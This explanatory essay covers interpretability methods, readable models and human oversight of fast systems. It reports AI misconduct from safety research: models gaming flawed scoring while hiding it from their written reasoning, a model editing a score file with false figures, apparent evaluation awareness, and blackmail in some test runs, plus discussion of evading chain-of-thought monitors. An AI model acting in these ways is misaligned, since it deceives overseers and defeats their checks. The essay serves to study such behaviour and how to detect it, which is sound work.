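Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers found when they looked inside a model as it added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. If the first route narrowed the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the answer had to be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5, as 6 + 9 does. The model learned this procedure through training on text, without being taught it.

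When asked how it got the answer, the model described the usual school method of adding the 6 and the 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

The difference would matter to an engineer correcting mistakes. An engineer who believed the model's description would look for forgotten carries, which would turn 95 into 85. If the graph is right, a fault in the rough route could just as well produce 105, which a forgotten carry wouldn't explain.

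Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding one graph took a few hours of work, even though the prompts were only tens of words long. That might be fast enough for an investigator after an accident, but not for a nurse responding to an alert. Other researchers can at least check the method, since Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, reports that several groups have rebuilt it for small models with public weights.

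### What can go missing in a proxy

The replacement model is a proxy, like LIME's weighted sum, and it has the same problem on a much larger scale. It can produce the right outputs through different steps from the original model. In one toy network whose true circuit the researchers already knew, a replacement of this kind matched the network's behaviour but turned a chain of several steps into a set of one-step routes. The usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this error, because the one-step routes needed fewer features.

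Researchers can test a mechanism they find in the proxy on the original model, as with the swap of Texas for California. But the original may also contain mechanisms that don't appear in the proxy. These could lie in the error nodes, in the layers that the replacement copies without explaining, or among connections the researchers discarded as weak. Barez and colleagues include this problem of proxy fidelity among the field's open questions.

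Proponents of mechanistic methods say that verifying that a model lacks some capability is one of the tasks that most need these methods, because behavioural tests cannot do it. But the graphs these methods produce describe a proxy for the model, and a proxy is worst at establishing absence, which is a serious limitation for safety. If a graph contains a harmful mechanism and interventions confirm it, an engineer can reasonably report that. Finding no such mechanism in the graph is much weaker grounds for declaring the model safe.

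### Turning internal states into words

Features and graphs still need an expert to interpret them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says such tools "don't speak for themselves". Two methods from 2026 instead produce text that anyone can read.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It takes the activations at some layer and lists the words that they make the model more likely to produce, either now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measure how a tiny change in its activations would alter the final layer, and average the results over a thousand prompts:

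J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h_final is the list at the last layer. J is the table of average effects, and "norm" rescales the result. W then converts it into a score for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because the activations in any one context may lead to a word for reasons specific to that context.

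The lens can reveal steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

Another experiment exposed a limit of the lens. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The patterns that the lens reads account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity, and well-practised skills largely bypass them. A harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might bypass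 them too. For this reason, among others, Gurnee and colleagues do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model's safety. The lens also detects only concepts that can be named with a single token (a word or part of one), and it does not show how the concepts relate to each other.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The results appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nanda's team reproduced several findings, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. Nanda was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the lens gives imperfect access to it. He expects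 many false positives and considers the lens better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them.

The other method produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

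loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list and ĥ the rebuilt one. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, on a scale where always guessing the average would score zero.

This loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by starting from ordinary summaries of text and penalising departures from normal language. Experts therefore get prose that anyone can read in place of numbers that nobody can, but the prose is sometimes wrong. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme was usually right and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words, so they look for recurring themes and check important claims by other means.

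### Written reasoning as a further window

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought can be read without special tools. A model can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor that reads the text may therefore see part of the actual computation.

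How much a model's written reasoning reveals depends on how faithfully it reflects what led to the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. Where the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

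These figures probably overstate the problem for difficult tasks, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but cannot carry out a long plan that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when they made a task hard enough for the model to need written reasoning, it had much more trouble hiding its actions from a monitor. So a chain of thought that shows nothing suspicious is better evidence against an elaborate scheme than against a simple bias.

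Tools that look inside a model can sometimes check its written account of how it reached an answer. When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate steps it had written out. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer.

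More recent work has examined whether a model recognises a test without mentioning it, which matters more to testers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. One would expect this pattern if the method works, although there is no independent record of what the model had represented.

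In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail. But according to Anthropic, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers removed the patterns for such words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. It may therefore have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda suggests that removing the patterns may merely have stopped the model from writing those words, which changed the text that followed, but still thinks some of the effect is real. If so, the lens provided evidence that researchers could not have obtained from any number of passed tests.

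Written reasoning may also become less informative, because larger models can do more computation between one word and the next. Nanda does not expect monitoring written reasoning to work forever.

### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. The more ambitious want a complete causal account of its computation, even if that takes a lot of resources. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended this aim in 2025. A complete account could let researchers predict what a model would do in untested conditions, whereas a tool that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on the next model. Some of these researchers train networks to be sparse, with few connections, so that there is less to explain.

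Pragmatic interpretability researchers start from a specific safety problem and use the simplest method that helps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved toward this approach in 2025 after a disappointing trial of sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the detector's training data. An ordinary probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse, most clearly on unfamiliar requests, where the features should have helped most if they had captured the concepts that the model itself used. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year Nanda and colleagues argued more broadly for measuring interpretability by its results on practical tasks.

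Despite this result, by 2026 Nanda was calling sparse autoencoders useful, though limited and flawed, and compared the new lens to them. The trial used a task for which the researchers already knew what to look for and had labelled examples, but features are more valuable when nobody knows what is wrong. The dispute therefore depends largely on which dangers people expect. A probe may be enough to catch a harm they can describe, but ruling out one that nobody has thought of would require something much closer to the complete account, which no one has produced for a large model.

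Both programmes increasingly depend on AI to do the work. If it takes three hours to understand what a model does with a thirty-word prompt, a 3,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, assuming the effort grows only in proportion to length. Language models already label features and propose circuits, and supporters hope they will soon run whole investigations.

That would bring back a difficulty Durán and Formanek faced with their verification methods, because the experts would need grounds for trusting the system that did the explaining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already met this problem on a small scale. The model that describes activations sometimes produces made-up details, so people have to check its descriptions by other means.

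### Whether understanding makes systems safer

Many interpretability researchers have assumed that understanding a model makes it safer. Barez and colleagues, who include several prominent contributors to the field, call this assumption "largely untested". Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible, and seldom ask whether a method that took fewer resources would have led to the same safeguard. The planted backdoor shows the gap between understanding a model and making it safer, since researchers could detect it with a probe long before they could dependably remove it.

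Defenders of interpretability reply that even partial understanding can help people find faults that ordinary testing misses, or explain faults that it finds. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and testers could not tell why from the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to describe the model's activations, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker despite the English prompts. This led them to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with replies left in the original language.

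In another case from the same model's pre-release audit, testers asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it instead edited the file that held the score. Anthropic reports that the word "manipulation" appeared in the lens's readout as the model wrote the false figures. Anyone who checked the file could see the edit, but the lens added evidence that it was not an innocent mistake, though a word in a readout does not prove intent.

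The Russian case is the more convincing of the two because the researchers did not have to trust the tool. They used its descriptions to decide where to look, and the faulty data confirmed their suspicion. Used this way, even a tool that is often wrong can be valuable, as long as checking a lead is less of a burden than missing a fault. Such a tool is most useful to engineers who want to correct a system, and much less useful to someone who must decide within minutes whether to act on an output and has no time to check the explanation.

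Outsiders also depend on the developer for access, because probes, patching and the lens all need a model's activations, which companies rarely give to customers or investigators. Most of the successes reported so far come from companies studying their own models, and these companies seldom report how many leads came to nothing. A better test is to plant a fault and compare investigators who have the tools with investigators who don't. Researchers have begun to run such experiments.

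## The case for using only models that experts can read

An engineer who explains a complex model with a separate tool has to check both the model and the explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions, such as those in courts and hospitals, should instead use readable models, whose whole decision rule a person can follow. People then read the same rule that produces the output, so they don't have to ask whether a separate explanation is faithful to it. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, Rudin and colleagues criticize reviews of the field for not separating the design of such models from the explanation of black boxes afterwards.

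### Rudin's dilemma

If an explanation always matched a black-box model, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

Anyone who has both the original model and the model used to explain it can run them on the same case and see whether the outputs agree, but it is harder to notice when they agree for different reasons. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied, so an explanation could reproduce a model's predictions with a rule about race even if the model never used race. Rudin believes this happened in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, and concluded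 that COMPAS depended on race.

One reply to the dilemma is that an explanation can leave out detail and still be true. A doctor who says that a drug lowers blood pressure by widening the blood vessels leaves out most of the chemistry but is not wrong. Similarly, "scores rise with the number of past arrests" can be true of a model even though nobody could work out a single score from it. The dilemma assumes that an explanation is meant to reproduce the model's output, as a proxy model is. A claim about one mechanism is not meant to do this, and researchers can test it directly, as Anthropic's did when they swapped Texas for California inside a language model.

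Rudin accepts some of this. Many explanation methods compute useful trends, and Rudin would call them "summaries of predictions". The remaining dispute is over how people may use a coarse account. An engineer can use a true trend to decide where to look for faults, but a defendant cannot use it to contest a particular score, because something else may have decided that case. So the dilemma is strongest for decisions about individuals, which are the ones Rudin cares about most.

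### Three kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that people apply in order until one fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced this one, with Rudin as a co-author, from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

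1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences is too old for the first rule but fits the second, so the list predicts arrest. His lawyer can see that the prediction would change if he had only one prior offence or were 24. The judge can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the present charge, and can allow for that separately. Both can also see that the list predicts arrest for every man of 19, even one with a clean record, which many people would think unfair.

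The list looks like something a person wrote from experience, but a program called CORELS found it by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS accepts an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so for each unfinished list the program calculates the lowest total that any completion of it could reach, and drops it if it has already found a complete list with a lower total. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that its answer is the best on the training data among lists made from the candidate rules it started with.

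A points score is even more familiar, since doctors have used hand-made ones for decades. Rudin gives an example, again produced by a program, that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for any prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being aged 18 to 24, and it subtracts a point for being 40 or older. The total gives a probability:

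risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

If the 22-year-old's two offences led to two ordinary arrests, he scores 2 and his risk is 73%. A 19-year-old man with a clean record scores 1, so his risk is 50%.

An additive model is more flexible. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β is a starting value, and each f is a curve that people can plot and inspect. In a recidivism model, the curve for age can fall steeply through the twenties and then level off, which a straight line can't do. The later terms cover pairs of inputs. In the imaginary fraud model from the previous section, SHAP split the effect of combining a suspicious address with a large amount between the two inputs. An additive model with a term for the pair would show that effect separately.

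### The rule list and COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions, such as how many of their friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. Its owner, Equivant, keeps the formula secret. When Angelino and colleagues tested COMPAS and their own rule list on the Broward County data, the rule list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference too small to show that either is more accurate. In an experiment described in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, 400 untrained people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

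This is good evidence that courts gain no accuracy from the secrecy. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if Equivant published it. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are a more relevant comparison, and Angelino and colleagues found that their rule lists matched the accuracy of those too.

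Short models are also less exposed to data-entry mistakes. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, since 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73. For the three entries that the rule list needs, the chance is 3%.

Readability did not make the predictions fairer, however. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly scored as higher risk. Angelino and colleagues found similar disparities in their list. But a critic of the list, unlike a critic of the score, knows where to look for the cause, because the disparity can only come from age, sex, prior offences and the arrest records used to judge the predictions.

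### Why a simple model might be just as good

Rudin's position would be much less attractive if readable models were usually less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman thought they were. But in 2001 Breiman also described what he called the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime: many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best one:

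R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the set of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss, or average error, of model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra loss that people are willing to accept.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that simplicity and accuracy don't conflict when the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is large. If each model is a point and models with similar outputs are close together, simple models are scattered throughout the space, because a smooth curve can pass close to many wiggly ones. A wide region of good models therefore almost certainly contains a simple one, though a tiny region may not.

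Noise makes the region wider. Whether the 22-year-old is arrested again depends partly on events that no court record contains, such as whether he finds work or whether a police car passes. A complex model can fit such chance events in its training data, but this doesn't help it predict outcomes for new defendants. Even the best possible model makes many mistakes, and many others make only slightly more.

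The argument depends on a simpler model of nearly equal accuracy existing. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this only under certain assumptions, and describes checking for such a model as a hard practical problem. The 2021 survey offers a rule of thumb instead. If several different kinds of model perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worthwhile. This rule could mislead if all the models tried were complex, because they might share an ability that simple models lack.

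A large Rashomon set also creates a difficulty for Rudin, because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. The rule list predicts that the 19-year-old man with a clean record will be arrested, while the points score puts his chance of arrest at 50%. The two models cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but he could reasonably ask why a court used one rather than the other. Reading the rule would show him how it applied to him, but not why the court chose it.

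### How much accuracy readable models lose on tables

Most bank, court and hospital data come as tables, and simple models have long done well on such data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand from more than 15 years earlier, which found that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

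Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City's power grid from repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in accuracy by 1% at most. But power engineers could read the simpler models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem, which improved accuracy far more than changing the method did. A benchmark can't measure this benefit because it keeps the data fixed.

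Recent benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They rated models with the Elo system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for each loss. They also calculated how much, on average, using the best model for each dataset would have reduced the error.

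| Model, after tuning and averaging several versions | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, a large set of decision trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine, an additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% |

The gap between the neural network and the additive model implies that the network would outperform it on about five datasets in six, but the margin may be small. If the additive model scored 0.900 out of a perfect 1 on a dataset, reducing its error by 14.4% would raise the score to about 0.914. That improvement might matter a great deal in a sepsis alert but very little in a marketing campaign.

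The gap between readable models and the best opaque ones has probably widened since. TabPFN is a neural network that learns from millions of artificial tables, then makes predictions on a new table without further training. Its maker, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the latest version beat carefully tuned tree models in over 80% of comparisons on the same 51 datasets, and that a paid version, which takes longer on each table, beat them in over 93%. Tree models like these had already beaten the additive model. In 2025 Rudin wrote that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That claim is now hard to maintain, although a win rate measures only how often a model is better, not by how much.

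The differences look smaller on medical data. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports results for XGBoost, a widely used tree model, and TabICL, a network similar to TabPFN, on eight clinical datasets. Their scores never differed by more than about 0.02. TabICL did better at predicting diabetes (0.845 to 0.828), and XGBoost did better on intensive-care records (0.792 to 0.771). By the survey's rule of thumb, such small gaps suggest large Rashomon sets, and so a good chance of finding a simple model that does as well.

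Much also depends on which readable model people try. In *XNNTab* (2025), a weighted sum came close to XGBoost on one of seven datasets (0.701 against 0.716) but did far worse on another (0.358 against 0.974), where a single decision tree scored 0.932. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, additive models and short formulas found by a search program usually did best. For sorting cases into two classes, no method led consistently, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would do best. An organisation that tries one readable model and gets poor results has therefore not shown that it needs a black box.

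Opaque models can help people build readable ones. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, fitted TabPFN to a table, used an attribution method to find which inputs it combined, and added the four most important combinations to an additive model. They ranked six models on predicting quantities from small tables. TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the additive model 2.26, XGBoost 3.30 and ordinary linear regression 4.33. People who use the additive model do not need to trust TabPFN or the attribution method, because they can test the finished model by itself.

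Additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. Payment fraud may be such a case, since thieves try to make each detail of a purchase look normal.

### Images, language and control

Rudin accepts that very complex networks outperform simple models in image recognition and language, because the data contain little noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are almost perfect.

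Images and text also lack inputs that mean something by themselves. A radiologist can understand a rule about a patient's age but not one about the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, and they lose little accuracy. People can judge whether the matched parts look alike, but another network still computes the similarity.

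Readable models can also work for control, where a system has to choose actions from moment to moment. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network that played the video game Pong, and the tree played perfectly. But they gave it inputs such as the position and speed of the ball instead of the raw screen. A car that steers by camera has to work out such things from the images, and nobody knows how to write a short rule for doing that.

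### Building concepts into a network

Some researchers try to make large networks partly readable by controlling how they train them. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes its decision in two steps:

input → concepts → output

A network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays can first estimate concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then calculate severity from those estimates alone. If the second step is a weighted sum, a radiologist can read it. If the network reports a bone spur that the radiologist doesn't see, the radiologist can correct that estimate and get a new answer. However, somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and the model can't use anything that the concepts leave out.

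Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to language. They work at Guide Labs with Julius Adebayo, whose 2018 experiment exposed heatmaps that ignored what a network had learned. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of over 33,000 concepts, which they extracted from millions of documents with an automatic labelling system. Just before the model chooses a word, it expresses its internal state as a sum of these concepts and a remainder that they don't cover. The score for each possible word is then exactly

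score = sum of the contributions of known concepts + contribution of the remainder

An engineer can see which concepts made a word more likely, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model. The concepts are part of the model's computation from the start, unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, so the engineer examines the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

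The concept layer seems to reduce capability only modestly. When the team trained models of many sizes with and without the layer, it made them slightly worse, and the gap did not grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power in training. The comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from the concepts and how much from the shorter training. Steerling-8B is also far smaller than today's leading models, so it is uncertain whether the loss would stay small at their scale.

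### Networks with few connections

The concept layer makes only the last step of the computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network readable. They trained small language models on computer code and, after each adjustment to the weights, set all but the largest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron then had just a few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

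The researchers wrote 20 simple Python tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit needed nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The models could still do the tasks after the researchers removed everything outside the circuits, but performance collapsed when they removed the circuits instead.

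Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict a failure. To close a list in Python, a model has to determine whether the list is inside another one. The circuit did this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A record of a system's results can't supply this sort of knowledge, because it shows a failure only after it has happened.

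Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day. The team has begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with connections that translate between the two, but researchers would then again have to establish whether the sparse model is a faithful proxy for the ordinary one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the original result by showing that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary networks.

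Steerling-8B and the sparse models suggest that making the end of a network readable is much easier than making the whole network readable. An engineer can read how Steerling-8B gets from concepts to words, but billions of ordinary parameters still determine which concepts are active.

### Readable rules with unreadable inputs

Even a model with a clear rule can be hard to understand. Nobody can keep 33,000 concepts in mind, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about seven items at once. If Stripe rebuilt its fraud detector as an additive model, an engineer could plot a curve for each of its 1,000 or more inputs and still have little idea what the model would do with a new payment. If one of those inputs were a score from a neural network, the engineer could see how the score affected the result but not how the network produced it.

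Additive models have a milder version of this problem with far fewer inputs. Koike (2026) observes in *BAM* that their curves and contour plots are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. To fix this, Koike allows each pair of inputs only one smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as a standard additive model and nearly as accurate as one with unrestricted pairs.

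A single decision may be understandable if the part of the model that produced it is short. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too big to understand as a whole, but any one case passes through only a few tests, and a customer can check those. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a network that can be checked in a similar way, because its prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A doctor can look up the patients who counted most and judge whether they resemble the current patient, but can't see why the network gave them the most weight.

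Whether experts can read a model depends on its inputs as well as its type. An expert can predict, check, correct and justify what a rule list with five familiar inputs does. As the number of inputs grows, experts first lose the ability to predict the list's behaviour in general, but they may still be able to justify a single decision for much longer.

### Requiring readable models where they do as well

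Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if a readable model exists that performs as well. This goes further than European law, which Rudin reads as requiring only an explanation. One reason for a mandate is that companies have little incentive to look for readable models, because they could not charge a licence fee for a model made of three short rules. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum instead and releasing the model to the public.

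Rudin's rule is compatible with much of London's case for judging systems by results. London objected to hospitals giving up accuracy for simplicity, and the rule would not require this. The two would disagree about cases where the readable model is slightly worse, and Rudin does not specify how small a difference can be ignored. A hospital might reasonably accept a loss of 0.01 in a model's score if doctors could then notice its mistakes, but it would need evidence that they do.

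It is also hard to show that no adequate readable model exists. CORELS can prove that a rule list is the best of its kind, but a points score or an additive model might still do better. A supplier that wanted to sell a black box could make a half-hearted attempt at a readable model and report failure.

Rudin's weaker proposal avoids some of this by requiring only that anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate readable models are on the same task. If the developer's readable model was poor, outsiders with access to the data could challenge it by building a better one. The requirement would make little difference to language models, which have no readable alternative, but it would work well for models that use hospital or court records. Epic, for example, would have to publish how well a short additive model performs on the same patients as its current sepsis model, and each hospital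 could decide whether the extra accuracy justified using a model its doctors cannot read.

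## Fast systems: limits that people set in advance

Some systems act before anyone could read their rules, even when those rules are readable. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) raised this problem early, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if they understand it only after it has finished its task, their criticism comes too late to prevent harm. He compared this to driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver can react and stop it.

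An off switch doesn't solve this by itself, because the operator of a fast machine may not know when to use it. Similarly, people with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand because they can't sense their body's position. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want.

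Arthur Samuel, who had written a program at IBM that learned to play checkers better than he did, replied in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reproduces, and any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's. This is a good answer to the worry that a machine might develop a will of its own, but Wiener's point about speed doesn't depend on that worry. A program can follow its programmer's rules exactly and still do great damage before the programmer notices.

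### Why people cannot review every decision

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a second, and a reviewer needs one minute for each and works eight hours a day:

1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 million decisions a day

60 × 8 = 480 reviews per person per day

86,400,000 ÷ 480 = 180,000 reviewers

Reviewing one decision in a thousand would need only 180 people. But a fault that affected one decision in a million would occur 86 times a day and appear in the reviewers' sample about once every twelve days. Hiring more reviewers also wouldn't shorten the delay that each review adds. Stripe's fraud detector has to decide while the customer waits, and a one-minute review would take at least 600 times as long as the detector does.

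People can supervise a system from three positions. A person in the loop approves each action before it takes effect. A person on the loop watches while the system acts and can step in. A person over the loop decides beforehand what the system may do and examines its records afterwards. What each can understand depends on the speed:

| Position | At one decision every ten minutes | At 1,000 decisions a second |
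|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Each decision, if the model and the data allow it | Almost no decisions, unless the system waits |
| On the loop | Most decisions, and whether the system is going wrong | Totals, trends and alerts that software has prepared |
| Over the loop | The limits, and past decisions | The limits, and a sample of past decisions |

### Review in name only

Organisations can keep a person in the loop long after that person has stopped exercising judgement. The best-known example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham's investigation of it, published in April 2024 by the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a summary by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before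 authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. UPI (2024) quotes similar words from an officer cited in *The Guardian*, but this may not be separate evidence because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with that newspaper, according to Fortune (2024).

A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributed the twenty-second approvals to officers more generally and added that they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, an officer who approved 30 targets a day would expect about three to be mistakes, and checking that each target was a man would catch few of them.

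The IDF, Israel's military, denies using AI to identify militants. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, since the main dispute is over what analysts did after the software's initial analysis. The directives don't show how analysts behaved under pressure, and the few unnamed officers may not have been typical.

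Commanders could have allowed more than twenty seconds for each target and approved fewer targets, so Lavender's speed did not force anyone to decide that quickly. The experts in +972's later article also put the responsibility on human decisions. Limits set in advance would therefore have worked in this case only if commanders had wanted them to hold.

A less extreme version of the same problem affects people who use AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve so many requests that they stop paying attention. Agents also produce plans, actions and results faster than users can review them, so experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

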